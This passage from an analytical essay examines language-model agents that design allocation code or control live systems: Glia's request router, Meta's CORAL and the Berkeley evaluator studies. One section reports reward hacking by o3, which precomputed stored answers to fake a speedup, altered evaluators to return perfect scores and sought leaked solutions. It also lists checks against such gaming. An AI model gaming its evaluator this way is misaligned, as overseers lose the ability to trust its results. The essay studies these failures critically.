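In *Glia*, Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) share Google's preference for code. They write that learned controllers have often been "incomprehensible" and "fragile", and that few have been deployed despite hundreds of papers. Their criticism has some credibility because one of them, Mohammad Alizadeh, also worked on DeepRM and Pensieve.

The Glia paper also criticises evolutionary search for mostly trying variations of code without analysing why one works. Glia instead divides the work among several language-model agents that form hypotheses, run experiments, analyse measurements and revise the design. An engineer describes the task and supplies a simulator or test system.

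In its main example, Glia designs a router that sends requests for a language model to one of several graphics processors. The baseline picks the processor with the shortest queue. Glia tried about ten simple variations without significant improvement, then collected more detailed measurements. It found that 26% of requests had to restart after losing their space in memory, and that these took 48.1 seconds on average, compared with 37.4 for the others, so it looked for routing rules that avoid memory shortages.

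The resulting router's average completion time was 2.2 times lower than the baseline's and 1.6 times lower than that of a program found by OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Glia took two hours to match a router that had taken a human expert two weeks. When a language model was asked directly for a router, the 100 programs it wrote were consistently worse than the expert's.

The published measurements explain only part of the gain. If every restarted request had taken 37.4 seconds, the overall average would have fallen by just 7%, whereas a factor of 2.2 is a reduction of 55%. Restarts also waste processor time and so delay other requests. Avoiding those delays may account for the rest of the gain, but the two averages alone do not show this. The comparison also excludes a feature of many production routers, which send requests that begin with the same text to the same processor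 so that it can reuse earlier calculations. Hamadanian and colleagues switched this feature off to concentrate on the basic routing.

### CORAL: adjusting a live recommender

*CORAL*, which researchers at Meta published in September 2026, uses a language model to control a running system. The model chooses how much computing each group of users receives on one of Meta's platforms, from light to compute-intensive processing, within a fixed total budget. CORAL changes the settings for whole groups every three days, while MaRCA solves a similar problem separately for every request.

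In each cycle, the model receives statistics on every group's engagement and cost, its own decisions from the last three cycles, and the estimated effects of those decisions, then proposes changes. A conventional optimiser checks the total cost and, if the proposal is over budget, replaces it with the nearest combination that fits. The model therefore cannot exceed the budget to raise engagement, as it could if overspending only subtracted a penalty from the objective.

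This protection is limited because it depends on the estimated cost of serving users over the next three days, and the paper notes that conditions change in ways the agent can't observe. Also, the "nearest" combination is the one closest to the model's proposal, so it may not have the highest engagement.

In an A/B test involving millions of users, the first round covered some user groups and saved millions of dollars a year in serving capacity. The second round extended the change to more groups and increased the savings by 44%. Engagement did not change by a statistically significant amount. The extra savings came from covering more users, so they don't show that the agent made better decisions for any given group.

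The paper also gives no margin of error for engagement. In a separate test, where CORAL divided a fixed budget among sources of candidate videos, the researchers count a 0.16% rise in viewing sessions as a success. A 0.16% loss should then count as a failure, but without the margin of error, readers can't tell whether the capacity test could have detected one.

That other test gives better evidence that feedback helps. The first round raised watch time slightly but had no clear effect on sessions. The second overcorrected and had no measurable effect, and sessions improved only after several more cycles. Without an A/B result, however, the agent compares the periods before and after a change. With three-day cycles, that can mean comparing a weekend with weekdays.

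Running the language model cost only tens of dollars per deployment, because the system calls it a few times per cycle rather than for every user. The paper does not compare the system with a conventional optimiser that uses the same statistics, so the language model's contribution is unclear.

### The scorer is the reward

When a language model writes allocation code, the evaluator that scores each program serves as the reward. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied three code-writing tools to ten computer systems problems. In a SIGOPS summary of the same title, they call a flawed evaluator the main cause of flawed solutions and warn that the AI "will exploit loopholes to maximize its score", though they do not describe a particular loophole there.

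In one of the Berkeley experiments, the task was to finish computing jobs by a deadline as cheaply as possible, using either full-price machines or discounted "spot" machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time. The evaluator accepted only programs that met every deadline. It therefore rejected some early programs that cut costs aggressively and looked promising, but built up delays until they could no longer finish in time. If it had scored cost alone, a program that never ran the job would have scored best. Running jobs with the final program cost 17% less than with a baseline that the researchers had adapted themselves. The program is certain to meet the deadlines only on the 106 recorded traces in the evaluation.

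*Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model. When asked to make a script run faster, the model gamed the measurement in all 21 runs by calculating the answer beforehand and storing it, so that the script only appeared fast. In 12 of 28 runs on another programming task, it either altered the evaluator to return a perfect score or looked for leaked solutions. On a different collection of tasks, it behaved this way in only 8 of 1,087 runs. These figures cover one model from 2025 and no allocation code, but an evaluator that times a scheduling program could be gamed in the same way.

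*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists several checks that researchers have compared, including tests that the model never sees, reviews by another language model, and records of which files the model edited. A script that returns a stored answer fails when an engineer runs it on a new input. A record of edited files would reveal changes to the evaluator's code. Neither check helps when the evaluator works as intended but measures the wrong thing.

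Another Berkeley task illustrates that problem. Some language models consist of many parts, called experts, spread over several graphics processors, and an algorithm moves the experts as demand changes. The score gave equal weight to how evenly the algorithm spread the load and how quickly it ran. The best program took 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times faster than the previous best, but spread the load no better. Under the earlier algorithms, the average processor carried only about two-thirds as much load as the busiest one. Whether saving 18 milliseconds is worth more than reducing that imbalance depends on how often the experts have to move, which the score did not include.

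### Does readable code expose a wrong objective?

An engineer reading Borg's formula can see that it divides by zero if a job requests no memory. The formula also ranks the emptier of two equally balanced machines higher, which could leave few machines free for very large jobs. It has no term for how long a job has waited, so the engineer would need to check that Borg handles waiting elsewhere. To find such behavior in a neural network, engineers would have to test its choices on many inputs, as Facebook's engineers did before replacing ABRL's network with a linear rule.

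Reading a program can also reveal that it depends on its evaluator. Another of the Berkeley tasks was to order database transactions so that they interfere with one another as little as possible. The published outline of the winning program shows that it repeatedly calls the simulator's cost function to compare possible orders. This is legitimate when all the transactions are known beforehand, but it means the program's choices are only as good as the simulator's costs.

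Other generated code is less clear. The Berkeley program for a simpler version of the spot-machine problem contains at least seven margins, thresholds and waiting times. An engineer can follow each line and still not know whether a job will always finish on time. Hamadanian and colleagues also found it hard to interpret a router that an evolutionary search produced. It was a weighted sum of several measurements, which they consider typical of learned policies.

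Reading a program's code also doesn't show what its designers should have asked for. Even if the expert-placement program is easy to read, an engineer would need to know how often experts move before objecting to it. A direct test would show engineers the same flawed policy as code and as a neural network, and count how many found the flaw in each form. None of these papers appears to report such a test.

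A scoring formula can itself be readable and still escape notice. For a task that reorders database tables so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work, *Let the Barbarians In* prints the score as

0.95 × share of work reused + 0.05 × 1 ÷ (1 + running time)

and describes it as an equally weighted average. The difference is large. Suppose one program takes 3 seconds and another takes 1 second, so that the running-time fraction rises from 0.25 to 0.5. With equal weights, the faster program could reuse almost 25 percentage points less work and still win. With the printed weights, it could give up only about 1.3 points.
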